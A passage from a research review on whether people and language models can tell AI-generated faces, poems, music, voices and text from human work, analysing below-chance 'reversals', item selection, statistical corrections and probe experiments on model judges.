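Miller and colleagues say that preselecting realistic AI faces biased Tucciarelli's result towards hyperrealism. They overlook that the photographs in the first study went through the same selection, so selecting the AI faces cannot explain its d′ of −0.13. A better reason for caution is that the negative d′ did not recur when two further groups judged the selected faces. They scored 0.15 and 0.05.

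Choosing convincing AI items does not always produce below-chance results. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, ran each prompt several times in the image generator Midjourney and kept the most realistic results. The photographs were random picks from a large web collection, filtered for quality. The 165 participants recognised 52% of the AI images and called 44% of the photographs AI, which gives a d′ of about 0.2, slightly above chance.

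The method of selection may explain the difference. Removing images with visible faults takes away a helpful cue. If judges had no other cues, d′ would fall to zero. It can fall further only if misleading cues remain, whose effect the faults had masked. Selecting items because people find them human-like can instead favour whatever misleads judges. Jakesch's classifiers selected profiles in this way, and d′ fell from zero to −0.36.

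### Choosing the human items

In the poetry experiment, Porter and Machery used ChatGPT's first attempts, so any selection was among the human poems. The ones they chose were not very well known. Davis, who knows poetry well, recognised only two of the 50. He describes the human poems as "rather difficult and spiky", and four of the five by Chaucer were in Middle English.

A poem that few people can read is a poor example of human writing, but it doesn't necessarily make readers suspect a machine. Because readers knew which poet they were judging, Middle English might have helped them recognise the real Chaucer. The problem with the AI poems was that, besides the passage from Chaucer, they included a whole stanza by Emily Dickinson and a famous opening line by Lord Byron, both copied word for word.

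People can react badly to unfamiliar human poems even when no AI is involved. Davis recalls an experiment by the critic I. A. Richards, published in 1929, in which students commented on poems without knowing who wrote them. They were cool towards a sonnet by John Donne, and some sneered at a poem by D. H. Lawrence, but they praised poems that Davis considers mediocre. Readers who judge authorship by how much they like a poem would suspect poems like Donne's and Lawrence's of being AI-generated, whatever the alternatives were.

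*Creating a digital poet* (2026) used poems by better-known poets and found no reversal. Fifty humanities students and graduates each judged three of these poems and three by a language model that had received seven months of expert feedback. They called 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems human. The choice of human poems may have affected this result, but so may the readers' literary education. With only 300 judgments, the experiment also could not rule out a reversal as small as the one Porter and Machery found.

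An older test with a similar result, by Hopkins and Kiela (2017), used poems from an early type of neural network. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* reports that readers misattributed 53.8% of the AI poems and 48.6% of the human ones. That gives a balanced accuracy of 48.8%, close to chance.

### Many judgments of few items

Porter and Machery's 46.6% accuracy comes from 16,340 judgments of only 100 poems, with about 163 readers for each poem. If the judgments were independent, the standard error would be 0.4 percentage points, and the result would be almost nine standard errors below chance. But readers of the same poem tend to make the same mistakes. If one human poem happens to sound mechanical, it will mislead many of its 163 readers, so their answers provide much less evidence about human poetry than judgments of 163 different poems would.

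A standard formula corrects for this:

effective number of judgments = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the total number of judgments, m is the number per item, and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between items. If the share of readers answering "AI" has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points among poems of the same origin, ρ is about 0.15²/0.25, or 0.09, and the 16,340 judgments are equivalent to about 1,050 independent ones. The standard error rises to 1.5 points, which puts the result 2.2 standard errors below chance. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the judgments are equivalent to about 600 independent ones, and the result is 1.7 standard errors below chance, which is not significant by the usual standard.

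The 16,340 judgments leave little doubt that readers did worse than chance on these 100 poems. They are much weaker evidence of how readers would do on another 100, even if the researchers chose those in the same way. Recruiting more readers would hardly help, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the poems.

Researchers can also estimate the variation between items from the data, using a regression with an effect for each judge and each item:

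log-odds of answering "AI" = a + b × (1 for an AI item, 0 for a human item) + judge effect + item effect

A negative b indicates a reversal. Without item effects, the model counts the peculiarities of each poem as evidence about AI or human poems in general. Adding item effects usually changes the estimate of b only slightly but makes it less certain, especially when there are few items.

Tucciarelli and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to their first study. The odds that participants would call a face real were 1.77 times as high for GAN faces as for photographs (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.49), so the reversal remained significant after allowing for differences between images. However, the model also adjusted for attractiveness, which enlarged the difference because the GAN faces were more attractive on average and this made them seem less real. Without that adjustment, the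 average d′ and c imply an odds ratio of only about 1.2.

A rough calculation shows which other reversals could have arisen by chance from the choice of items. Among Miller's 200 faces, the share of participants answering "AI" ranged from 7% to 90%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 15 points. The table is based on a more cautious assumed standard deviation of 20 points for every experiment and includes only the uncertainty that comes from the items.

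| Experiment | AI items | Human items | F − H (points) | Standard error (points) | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White StyleGAN2 faces, Miller's new experiment | 100 | 100 | 15 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| ChatGPT faces, fictional people | 48 | 48 | 18 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Poems by ChatGPT-3.5 | 50 | 50 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| FLUX.1-dev pictures | 5 | 25 | 12 | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| Frank's images, German participants | 16 | 16 | 8 | 7.1 | 1.1 |

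The two large face reversals are too big to be explained by an unlucky draw of items, but the other three might disappear with new items. This calculation covers only luck. If researchers systematically favour convincing AI items or odd human ones, adding more items chosen the same way will not remove the bias.

### What selection cannot explain

Researchers who select realistic AI items argue that this reflects how people use AI content in real life. Miller and colleagues used AI faces without obvious faults, and argue that people who post AI faces online screen them the same way. Pavão makes the same point about people who share AI images. Tucciarelli and colleagues add that advertisers and deceivers will want the most realistic faces, and that a study of flawed faces would soon be obsolete because generators are improving.

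This is a good reason to test selected AI items if the aim is to learn how many circulating fakes people will miss. It is less convincing as a defence of a below-chance score, because that score also depends on the human items, and people also choose which photographs of themselves to post. A test that imitates the internet should therefore select both AI and human items realistically. Tucciarelli's table shows how much the result can change when only one side is selected.

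The stronger reply for the StyleGAN2 faces is that the reversal occurred only with White faces. All the AI faces came from the same generator, and all the photographs came from the same collection. If screening out visible faults were enough to reverse people's judgments, it should have done so for the other faces too. A sceptic could answer that the generator made better White faces, so those that passed the screening were more convincing. But then the cause would be the generator and its training data, which is Miller's explanation.

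Testing new faces is a better way to check whether the reversal extends beyond one set of faces than showing the same faces to new people. Miller's second group of participants saw the same White faces as Nightingale and Farid's, so their matching results could not settle this. Gray and colleagues used different AI faces and found a reversal of about the same size.

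## Does the effect extend to music and voices?

Testing people on music and speech shows more about how general the reversal is than testing them on another set of faces would. If people reverse the labels because AI output in general seems more human than human work, they should do the same with recordings. There is no reason to expect this in sound if the reversal depends on particular generators, instructions or items.

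### Telling AI songs from human ones

Early AI music was fairly easy to spot. Yan (2024), in *Generating rhythm game music with jukebox*, asked 32 members of a youth orchestra to judge 16 excerpts, half of them by Jukebox, an older music generator. They labeled 70% of the AI excerpts and 39% of the human ones as AI, a d′ of about 0.8.

In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) tested a newer generator, Suno, using songs that its users had shared on Reddit. The human songs came from a 2019 collection of independent artists' work, which predates Suno. Every pair contained one AI song and one human song, but participants could also answer that both were AI, that neither was, or that they could not say.

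Each participant judged two random pairs and two similar ones. The random pairs drew on five AI songs and five human songs in five genres, so a participant might compare hip-hop with metal. For the similar pairs, the researchers used software to measure how alike the recordings sounded and kept ten closely matched pairs from the same genre. A final pair consisted of the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and an AI song whose lyrics said that it was not human. The analysis covers the 308 people who recognised the Beethoven, answered that pair correctly and knew none of the other songs.

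These participants picked one song in a pair as AI-generated in 57% of their answers. Their picks were right 53% of the time for random pairs (d′ about 0.1), which is not significantly better than guessing, and 66% of the time for similar pairs (d′ about 0.6). For similar pairs with lyrics, accuracy reached 75%.

These figures leave out the other 43% of answers, in which participants said both songs were AI (20%), neither was (16%) or they could not say (7%). Counting each song separately and dropping the "cannot say" answers gives an H of about 58% and an F of about 46%. The resulting d′ is 0.3, with almost no bias, so these listeners neither reversed the labels nor favoured the answer "human".

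Similar songs were probably easier to tell apart because, when the styles match, more of the remaining difference comes from how the songs were made. Hip-hop and metal, by contrast, differ in many ways that have nothing to do with AI. Figueiredo and colleagues assigned pairs to listeners at random, and conclude from this that similarity causes better detection. But they did not assign *songs* to the two kinds of pair at random, and the random pairs used only ten songs, so the gap could come from the songs themselves. In their regression, which allows for differences between pairs, the effect of similarity is not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.10).

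Experience had a clearer effect. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years had about 3.5 times the odds of answering correctly of people who had played for less than a year. Knowing about AI music services multiplied the odds by about 2.4, and each additional year of age lowered them by about 3%. Formal musical education appeared to reduce accuracy, but it overlaps heavily with playing experience, and the effect disappeared when the researchers left playing experience out of the model.

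Figueiredo and colleagues suggested no cues to their participants, 140 of whom left comments. They wrote most often about vocals and lyrics, and often described songs as artificial, generic or robotic. Those who commented on vocals or technical aspects tended to be right more often, which fits the higher accuracy for similar songs with lyrics. In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) found that AI music contains odd chord progressions and passages that exceed the physical limits of performance, which a trained ear might catch.

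### A strong reversal on one pair of tunes

In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri, 2026), 152 participants heard four one-minute instrumental pieces, two calm and two upbeat. In each pair, one piece came from Suno and the other from a company that produces wellness music. About a third of the participants received no labels and had to say which piece was which.

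Listeners were right 57% of the time about the upbeat pair but 14% about the calm one. For the calm pair, 80% called the human piece AI and 76% called the AI piece human, which gives a d′ of about −1.5.

However, the whole reversal concerns two pieces of music, so it is not sound evidence that people reverse the labels for music in general.

The music experiment is better evidence about liking as a cue than the poetry experiment, in which different people rated the poems and judged who wrote them. Here the same people did both. Among listeners without labels, 69% preferred the AI piece in the calm pair and 39% preferred it in the upbeat pair. Of those who preferred the calm AI piece, 94% thought a person had composed it. Listeners mostly thought a person had composed the music they preferred, so they were usually wrong about the calm pair, where most of them preferred the AI piece.

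Beliefs about the composer may also have changed what people liked. When Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri labelled the music correctly, 41% preferred the calm AI piece, compared with 72% when they swapped the labels.

Other widely quoted findings about AI music reveal less about detection. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) told one group of listeners to expect both human and AI music and asked them to judge each clip's origin. But all 76 clips were AI-generated, so the study has no false-alarm rate and cannot show a reversal.

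Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri also cite a 2025 survey of 9,000 people by the streaming service Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos, in which 97% reportedly could not distinguish AI music from human music. This is a share of people, not of correct answers, so it depends on how many songs each person heard and what counted as success. If success meant classifying five out of five songs correctly, 97% of people guessing at random would fail, as would 67% of people with an 80% chance of being right about each song.

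### Voices that people cannot tell apart

Research on voices is more extensive. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested for the reversal found with faces. The researchers used two tools from the company ElevenLabs. One used about four minutes of recordings to produce *voice clones*, which copy a particular person's voice. The other produced *generic voices* to match a chosen gender, age and accent. The human voices were recordings of 40 people reading a sentence aloud.

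Three groups of 50 British listeners took part. The first compared recordings with generic AI voices, the second compared them with clones, and the third heard all three. Listeners detected the generic voices fairly well but could barely tell clones from recordings. No group called AI voices human more often than it called recordings human.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used the same company's cloning tool with 220 speakers and 300 listeners. Each listener classified 40 clips, some scripted and some spontaneous. Listeners detected 61% of the clones and mistook 33% of the real recordings for AI, so they did considerably better than Lavan's listeners.

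Müller (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people, covering 138 speech systems. The table includes these results, the 2021 baseline Müller compares them with, and the voice test by Ivory and colleagues, who used Lavan's clones. Where the studies give no usable d′ or c, the table gives values calculated from the average rates.

| Study | AI voices | H | F | d′ | c |
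|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavan, first group | Generic | 59% | 19% | 1.30 | 0.38 |
| Lavan, second group | Clones | 42% | 38% | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Lavan, third group | Generic | 61% | 28% | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Lavan, third group | Clones | 30% | 28% | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Ivory | Clones (Lavan's) | 51% | 44% | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Barrington | Clones | 61% | 33% | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Müller, 2021 baseline | Mixed systems | 73% | 27% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
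| Müller, 2026 | 138 systems | 71% | 36% | 0.92 | −0.10 |

(Lavan and colleagues print a d′ of 2.93 for generic voices in the third group, but their percentages imply a value of about 0.9.)

None of these values is negative. The three-country survey by Frank and colleagues also found d′ values for audio between 0.04 and 0.51.

The false-alarm rates in the table depend partly on what else the listeners heard. Lavan's first two groups judged the same 40 recordings of real voices, but called 19% of them AI when the AI voices were generic and 38% when they were clones. Convincing fakes apparently made people suspicious of real voices. Similar suspicion may help explain why Miller's participants called almost half of the real faces AI, although suspicion alone cannot make people call real faces AI more often than AI faces.

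Müller also found signs of growing suspicion. Since 2021, listeners' accuracy on real speech has fallen from 73% to 64%, while their accuracy on fake speech has stayed near 71%. Müller infers that people still hear the faults in synthetic speech as well as before but have come to distrust real speech. But AI and real speech must also have become harder to tell apart, because growing suspicion alone should have raised accuracy on fake speech to about 80%.

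One voice study reports accuracy below chance. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 simulated scam calls to 22 people, who classified 37.5% correctly. But the researchers counted "unsure" answers as errors. If a quarter of the answers were "unsure" and participants guessed the rest, their expected accuracy would be 37.5%. The study also reports a d′ of about zero, which fits guessing better than a tendency to mistake AI voices for human ones and vice versa. The clips featured only two human speakers and two AI voices.

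Participants in that study often took pauses and filler words such as "um" as signs that a speaker was human. The researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both the AI voices and the human speakers, so this cue didn't help participants tell them apart, but it didn't point them toward the wrong answer either.

Spoken conversation also differs from the text-based Turing test. According to *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judging spoken dialogues were right between 64% and 79% of the time, depending on how familiar they were with AI. In some dialogues, synthetic voices read scripts that closely resembled real conversations. These passed as human less often than real conversations did, so the voices themselves helped judges identify them. They still passed more often than most systems that had to hold the conversation themselves, so those systems must have had other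 weaknesses too.

### The same listeners with faces and voices

Ivory and colleagues tested the same 172 people on both faces and voices. The participants' mean d′ was 0.85 for Firefly's faces and 0.20 for ElevenLabs' voice clones. Unlike a difference between studies, this gap can't come from testing different people. People who did well with faces did not reliably do well with voices. The correlation was about 0.15, just short of significance (p = 0.053).

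Ivory and colleagues suggest that detection relies on separate skills for each medium and that any link between them would be too small to matter in practice, but the voice scores are too noisy to support the second claim. Each person judged only 20 recordings and 20 clones, so even if everyone had the same ability, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 0.4 in their d′ scores. The observed standard deviation was 0.45. Most of the differences between listeners may therefore be noise, which would hide a moderate link. A rough correction for noise in both tests raises the correlation to about 0.4.

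Participants also reported which features they relied on. For faces, accuracy was associated only with relying on skin smoothness, and for voices, only with relying on breathing. People who relied on inflection, the speaker's stress and tone, called more voices real but were not significantly more accurate.

The breathing result is doubtful, because Lavan and colleagues had already removed breaths from both the recordings and the clones. The editing may have left traces, but the result could also be a coincidence. With eight features tested, there is about a 12% chance that at least one would look this strong by luck. In Barrington's experiment, where breaths remained, the worst-performing fifth of listeners cited breathing as often as inflection. The best-performing fifth cited inflection more often than breathing, and mentioned pace more often than the worst-performing fifth did.

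### Why voices have not followed the faces

Lavan and colleagues suggest that voices may be harder to make hyperreal because speech unfolds over time and people are expert at following it. Unlike a portrait, speech has a rhythm that can sound wrong, as when a speaker pauses in the wrong place or keeps too steady a pace. Barrington's listeners did better with longer clips and with spontaneous speech. Every listener correctly classified six clips, all real recordings with background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations.

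Listeners gave similar reasons in *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), which compared real recordings with clones from a newer system, Qwen3-TTS. All three listeners noticed that real speakers varied their pace while clones usually kept it steady, and two noticed that the clones lacked breaths and microphone noise. The sample is very small, but the differences they heard did separate the real clips from the clones.

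Such cues could explain why Barrington's listeners did so much better than Lavan's with clones from the same tool. Lavan and colleagues removed background noise, breaths and silences, and used recordings without stutters or hesitations. Attending to pace did not help Ivory's participants, but their clips averaged 2.75 seconds, which leaves little time for pace to vary.

However, helpful cues alone do not explain why listeners did not score below chance. With StyleGAN2 faces, misleading cues pushed performance below chance once researchers had screened out visible faults. When Lavan and colleagues cleaned up the voices, d′ was still slightly above zero. If listeners misread any cues in those voices, the effect was too weak to outweigh the remaining helpful ones.

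One reason could be that voice clones are no more average than real voices. Ivory's participants rated clones and recordings as almost equally distinctive (3.22 and 3.21 out of 5). A clone imitates a particular person, so it should keep that person's peculiarities, whereas StyleGAN2 invents faces and tends to produce typical ones. Kramer's results with ChatGPT fit this idea, since participants reversed the labels for fictional people but not for celebrities whose photographs ChatGPT had copied.

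Generic voices are a problem for this explanation. Like StyleGAN2's faces, they don't represent a particular person, yet Lavan's listeners detected them much more easily than clones. They might have sounded average but had other faults that gave them away, or they might not have sounded average. Lavan and colleagues did not measure this.

Liking a voice does not seem to have misled listeners either. Lavan's first group rated the generic voices as more trustworthy than the recordings (58 compared with 54 out of 100) but called them human only half as often.

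Speech generators may also have been less advanced than image generators. In Müller's study, people detected only 61% to 66% of the speech from commercial systems and from systems built on language models, compared with 75% to 77% for two other types. But H still exceeded F even for the type that was hardest to detect. Better imitation alone should bring d′ towards zero but not below it.

*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) notes that listeners in some evaluations rate synthetic speech as more natural than recordings. Those listeners usually hear short, isolated sentences and score them from 1 to 5. A fluent synthetic sentence could score higher than an awkward recording without seeming more likely to come from a person.

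Lavan's listeners also rated some voice clones as more real than recordings of the people they copied, and others as much less real. Each voice had only one short clip, so these differences may not hold for other clips. But a researcher who kept only the most convincing clones and their originals would probably find a reversal, as in the most lopsided pairing of Tucciarelli's faces.

A test with current speech systems could separate the explanations if it compared clones and generic voices with both raw and cleaned recordings:

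- If listeners correctly use breath and timing, they should do better with raw recordings than with cleaned ones, as long as the generator does not reproduce those details.
- If earlier generators were simply behind, d′ should approach zero for both kinds of AI voice, even with raw recordings, and stay there as generators improve.
- If averaging causes the reversal, d′ should fall below zero for generic voices but not for clones, and the most average-sounding voices should fool listeners most often.

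## Is the distinguishing information absent or misread?

Listeners may score near zero with voice clones because the clones no longer differ from recordings in any useful way, or because the listeners miss a difference that is still there. Zhao and colleagues call the first case a failure of *encoding* and the second a failure of *readout*. Only a failure of readout can push accuracy below chance.

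If AI items matched human items perfectly, H would equal F in the long run, whatever rule a judge followed. A close but imperfect match limits how far a judge's accuracy can fall below chance, as well as how far it can rise above it. If the best possible judge is right 55% of the time in a balanced test, no judge can be right less than 45% of the time, because reversing such a judge's answers would give an accuracy above 55%.

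A reliably negative d′ is thus evidence that the items differ, but a d′ of zero is harder to interpret. The items may not differ, the judge may overlook a difference, or helpful and reversed cues may cancel out, as they roughly did for Jakesch's readers. Telling these cases apart requires a measure of the information in the items that doesn't depend on the judge. The classifier that sorted 94% of Miller's faces correctly is one such measure, and Davis's rhyme rule for poems is another.

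### What the texts reveal and what people use

Zhao and colleagues built such a measure into one large experiment. Their texts were answers to eight *Strange Stories*, short social scenes that psychologists use to test whether someone understands what the characters are thinking. They kept only correct answers, so that nobody could identify the source by spotting faulty reasoning. They then paired human answers with AI answers, making 119 pairs with GPT-4 and 120 with GPT-5. Each of 3,824 people judged one pair, rated their confidence and explained their choice.

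The researchers then measured 12 features of every answer, such as length, typos, repetition and punctuation. They chose features that judges had mentioned in their explanations, so people can notice them. A simple statistical model used the differences between the two answers in a pair to predict which one a person had written. It was right for 98.3% of the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs. GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than people's and contained fewer typos. GPT-5's answers were not longer than people's, but they had denser punctuation and fewer typos.

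GPT-4 and GPT-5 also acted as judges, each with its own answers paired with human ones. The table gives d′ as published and on the yes/no scale, along with overlap and alignment.

| Judge | AI answers by | Asked to find | d′, published | d′, yes/no scale | Overlap | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | AI answer | 1.36 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| People | GPT-4 | Human answer | 1.10 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
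| People | GPT-5 | AI answer | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| People | GPT-5 | Human answer | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | AI answer | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Human answer | −1.11 | −0.78 | 0.84 | −0.76 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | AI answer | 2.09 | 1.48 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | Human answer | 2.01 | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

People did worse with GPT-5's answers than with GPT-4's but stayed above chance. Some of the decline occurred because the texts had become more alike. On the yes/no scale, the statistical model's accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 3.0 for GPT-4 and 2.0 for GPT-5. But people's average d′ fell proportionally further, from 0.87 to 0.37, so they also used a smaller share of the available information.

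The effect of the question's wording is more evidence that judges misread information that is present. When they see one answer from an AI and one from a person, identifying either answer also identifies the other. Yet with GPT-5's answers, people did considerably better when asked to find the AI than when asked to find the person. The texts were the same in both tasks, so the difference must come from how people approached them.

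### Using a cue and using it the right way round

Overlap and alignment compare two lists of weights. In the first, eᵢ is how strongly feature i indicates a human writer, corresponding to cue validity in the lens model. In the second, rᵢ is how strongly it moves judges towards choosing an answer as the human one, corresponding to cue use.

overlap = Σ|eᵢ||rᵢ| / (‖e‖‖r‖)

alignment = Σeᵢrᵢ / (‖e‖‖r‖)

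The denominator removes the overall size of the weights, so only their pattern matters. Overlap ignores the weights' signs and runs from 0 to 1. It is high when judges rely on informative features, even if they misread them. Alignment keeps the signs, so it runs from −1 to 1. If length were the only informative feature and the only one judges used, overlap would be 1. Alignment would be 1 if judges correctly took long answers to be AI-generated, and −1 if they took them to be human-written.

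Cues that are used correctly add to both overlap and alignment, while reversed cues add to overlap but subtract from alignment. Reversed cues therefore contribute half the difference between the two measures. They make up 5% to 7% of the overlap for people judging GPT-4's answers, about 20% for people looking for the human answer among GPT-5's pairs, and about 95% for GPT-4 looking for the human answer.

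People's difficulty with GPT-5 was mostly not a reversal. When they looked for the human answer, their overlap of 0.57 was no better than the overlap Zhao and colleagues got by shuffling the features at random. They still relied on length, which had been an excellent cue for GPT-4 but did not distinguish GPT-5's answers from people's. Relying on an outdated cue like this adds noise and pulls d′ towards zero. It would push d′ below zero only if the new model's answers were shorter than people's.

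GPT-4, by contrast, tended to choose the longer answer, so it was usually right when asked to find the AI's answer and usually wrong when asked to find the person's. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a reversed association between length and source. However, a general tendency to choose longer answers would produce both results, even if GPT-4 did not consistently associate length with source.

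GPT-5 did not make this mistake. It treated dense punctuation and repetition as signs of AI and typos as signs of a person, whichever answer it was asked to find. Its d′ of about 2 was also close to the maximum, which is about 2.6 on the published scale. The usual correction for extreme rates sets that limit, because the researchers computed d′ separately for each pair from four judgments per order.

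The analysis also compared judges' explanations with the features that actually predicted their choices. When people judged GPT-4's answers, their explanations matched their choices fairly well, with an alignment of 0.62 to 0.64. GPT-5's explanations of its own choices reached only 0.30. It usually named features it had used but sometimes got the direction of their effect wrong. For example, it described detail as a sign of AI, although more detailed answers made it more likely to choose "human". An accurate judge can therefore give misleading reasons, so a study that relies on explanations alone may misidentify the cues judges used.

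### Machines and people reading the same conversations

Zhao's reversal has a precedent in Stuart Watt's 1996 proposal for an *inverted Turing test*, in which a machine is the judge. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) used 500 transcripts from an earlier Turing test, half with a human witness and half with an AI witness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged every transcript, and 109 students read 50 each.

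The original interrogators were right about these witnesses 64.8% of the time, the students 48.6%, GPT-4 36.4% and GPT-3.5 31.4%. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 never mistook the old chatbot ELIZA for a person, so they hadn't simply swapped the labels.

The reversal is clearest for the most convincing witness, a version of GPT-4 with well-chosen instructions. As a judge, GPT-4 called this witness human 70.9% of the time and real people human only 34.8% of the time, for a d′ of −0.94 and almost no lean towards either answer (c = 0.08). The students called the same witness human 78% of the time and real people human 58.2% of the time, for a d′ of −0.57 and a lean towards "human" (c = 0.49). The witness had stood out by fooling earlier interrogators, so its selection probably contributes to both negative d′ values.

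The transcripts did contain evidence of their source. Rathi and colleagues used a small language model to measure how much less probable a message became after slight changes to its wording. AI messages tended to lose more probability than human ones, and a single cut-off on this measure classified 69% of the transcripts correctly. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same transcripts, which slightly inflates the figure, but it is still far above GPT-4's accuracy.

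GPT-4's reversal also depended on how it saw the material. When it judged 50 transcripts in a row, with its earlier verdicts still in view but no feedback, its accuracy rose to 58%. (The paper says this matches the students' accuracy of 58.2%, but that figure is how often they recognised human witnesses.)

### Looking inside the judge

Researchers can usually only infer from a judge's answers which information reached the judge. When the judge is a language model, they can test this more directly by recording the numbers the model computes between reading a text and answering. They can then train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to detect a property of the text from these numbers. If a probe can distinguish AI texts from human ones but the model cannot do so in its answers, the information reached the model but was not reflected in its answers.

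Laubrock applied this test to six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, using German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. Probes separated AI texts from human texts well in every model, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. Classifiers that only counted words did as well or better, so the evidence was in ordinary vocabulary and style.

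The models' answers were much worse. Many had a d′ near zero, and some were far below it. After *post-training*, which uses example dialogues and feedback to turn a text predictor into an assistant, Qwen3 8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments and Gemma 3 12B scored −0.81 on the chats. These scores are based on how strongly each model favored "AI" over "human" for each text. In most conditions, a model favored the same answer for nearly every text, so the balanced accuracy of its answers would have been close to 50%. In those conditions, the reversal appears only when the texts are ranked by how strongly the model favored "AI".

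Post-training made the answers worse on average. Across the six model families, d′ fell by 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), and it fell in 14 of 18 comparisons between a model before and after post-training. Including two other versions of the prompt reduced the average drop to 0.29. Results varied a great deal, and d′ fell with all three versions in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

The models seem to have relied on an outdated idea of AI writing. On the chats, most post-trained models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and hard-to-read sentences as signs of AI. But newer models had written the AI messages to sound like a private group chat, and the students' messages had more adjectives and long words. Laubrock suggests that the models had learned the common description of AI text as formal and elaborate, which fits older assistants better. This explanation is plausible but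 untested, and Qwen3 already misread these features before post-training.

Laubrock copied internal states between two versions of the same model to find where post-training had its effect. In one model, Apertus, d′ on the textbook summaries had fallen from 0.43 to −0.04 during the first stage of post-training. Halfway through the network, giving the later version the earlier version's internal states for the question and answer prompt raised d′ to 0.41, while giving it the earlier version's states for the text left d′ at −0.11. So at that depth, the two versions differed in how they used the text to answer the question. In earlier layers, changes in how Apertus processed the text also accounted for part of the drop.

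### Training a reversal

Laubrock also produced a reversal deliberately. He trained several versions of OLMo 2 7B, starting from the model before post-training, on the same 20,000 conversations. For some versions, he added about 2,000 news texts labelled "human" or "AI". The labels were correct, random, or based on the stereotype that more formal texts are AI-generated. The table shows each version's d′ on texts outside the training set.

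| Added labels | Similar news texts | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Random | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Formality stereotype | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |

Training on correct labels made the model much better at judging news and textbook summaries but pushed it below chance on the chats. The features that mark AI news tend to mark *human* messages in these chats. Word-counting classifiers trained on the news texts also scored below chance on the chats (d′ of about −0.5), so the reversal comes from the texts, not from anything peculiar to language models.

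The model still had the information to judge the chats correctly, since a probe trained on the chats reached a d′ of 1.32. But its answers followed what it had learned about news. Across the 300 chat messages, they correlated at 0.68 with the scores of a probe trained only on news, compared with 0.04 for the version trained on random labels.

A judge who has learned a valid cue can therefore still score below chance by using it where it doesn't hold. The poetry readers who took nonsense as a sign of AI may have made this mistake, since that cue had worked for older models.

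The training experiment does not explain the drop after ordinary post-training. The version trained without authorship labels did not reproduce the drop seen in the official OLMo 2 model. A search of the official model's 939,344 training conversations found no request to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text.

### Newer models read the information correctly

The failures above come from small or older models. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), 15 models from three generations each wrote 1,000 texts, then judged all the models' texts along with 1,000 human ones. Average accuracy rose from 52.0% for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 93.7% for models from 2026. The oldest models called nearly everything human, the middle generation more often flagged human texts as AI, and most of the newest made few errors of either kind. Models had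 no consistent advantage in judging their own texts.

A strong bias toward answering "human" can hide a judge's tendency to flag human texts more often than AI ones. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the middle-generation judges, had a mean accuracy of 48.5%, about what it would have scored by answering "human" every time. But that accuracy and its published F1 score, a standard measure of detection, together imply that it flagged about 1% of AI texts (H) and about 4% of human texts (F). It was about three times as likely to flag a human text as an AI one, and its d′ was about −0.5.

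Texts by newer models were harder to detect on average, but still distinguishable. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 99.2% of the time across texts by all 15 models.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to December 2026. Accuracy at identifying who wrote a text's prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. In a larger test, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of entirely AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English. Poor human detection of this kind of prose therefore cannot be due to a lack of information in the text.

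The result may not extend to text designed to pass as human or to very short messages. The documents Desai and colleagues used averaged 751 words, far longer than a chat message. The models also did worst, at about 80%, when an AI had rewritten or polished a person's text.

### What machine judges can show about people

These experiments show that a judge can take in the right information and still give reversed answers, for example when cues learned from one kind of material point the other way in another. This requires only that the judge keep reading the cues the same way after the material changes, so it could happen with people as well as language models.

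But the experiments do not show that people's reversals arise in the same way as the models', since judges can reach similar accuracy, and even give similar reasons, while judging differently. Several models did worse than chance on the German chats, but people in a separate experiment did better than chance, with an AUC of 0.82. In the study by Rathi and colleagues, the students and GPT-4 gave similar reasons for their verdicts, such as an informal tone, yet they agreed on only 56% of the transcripts.

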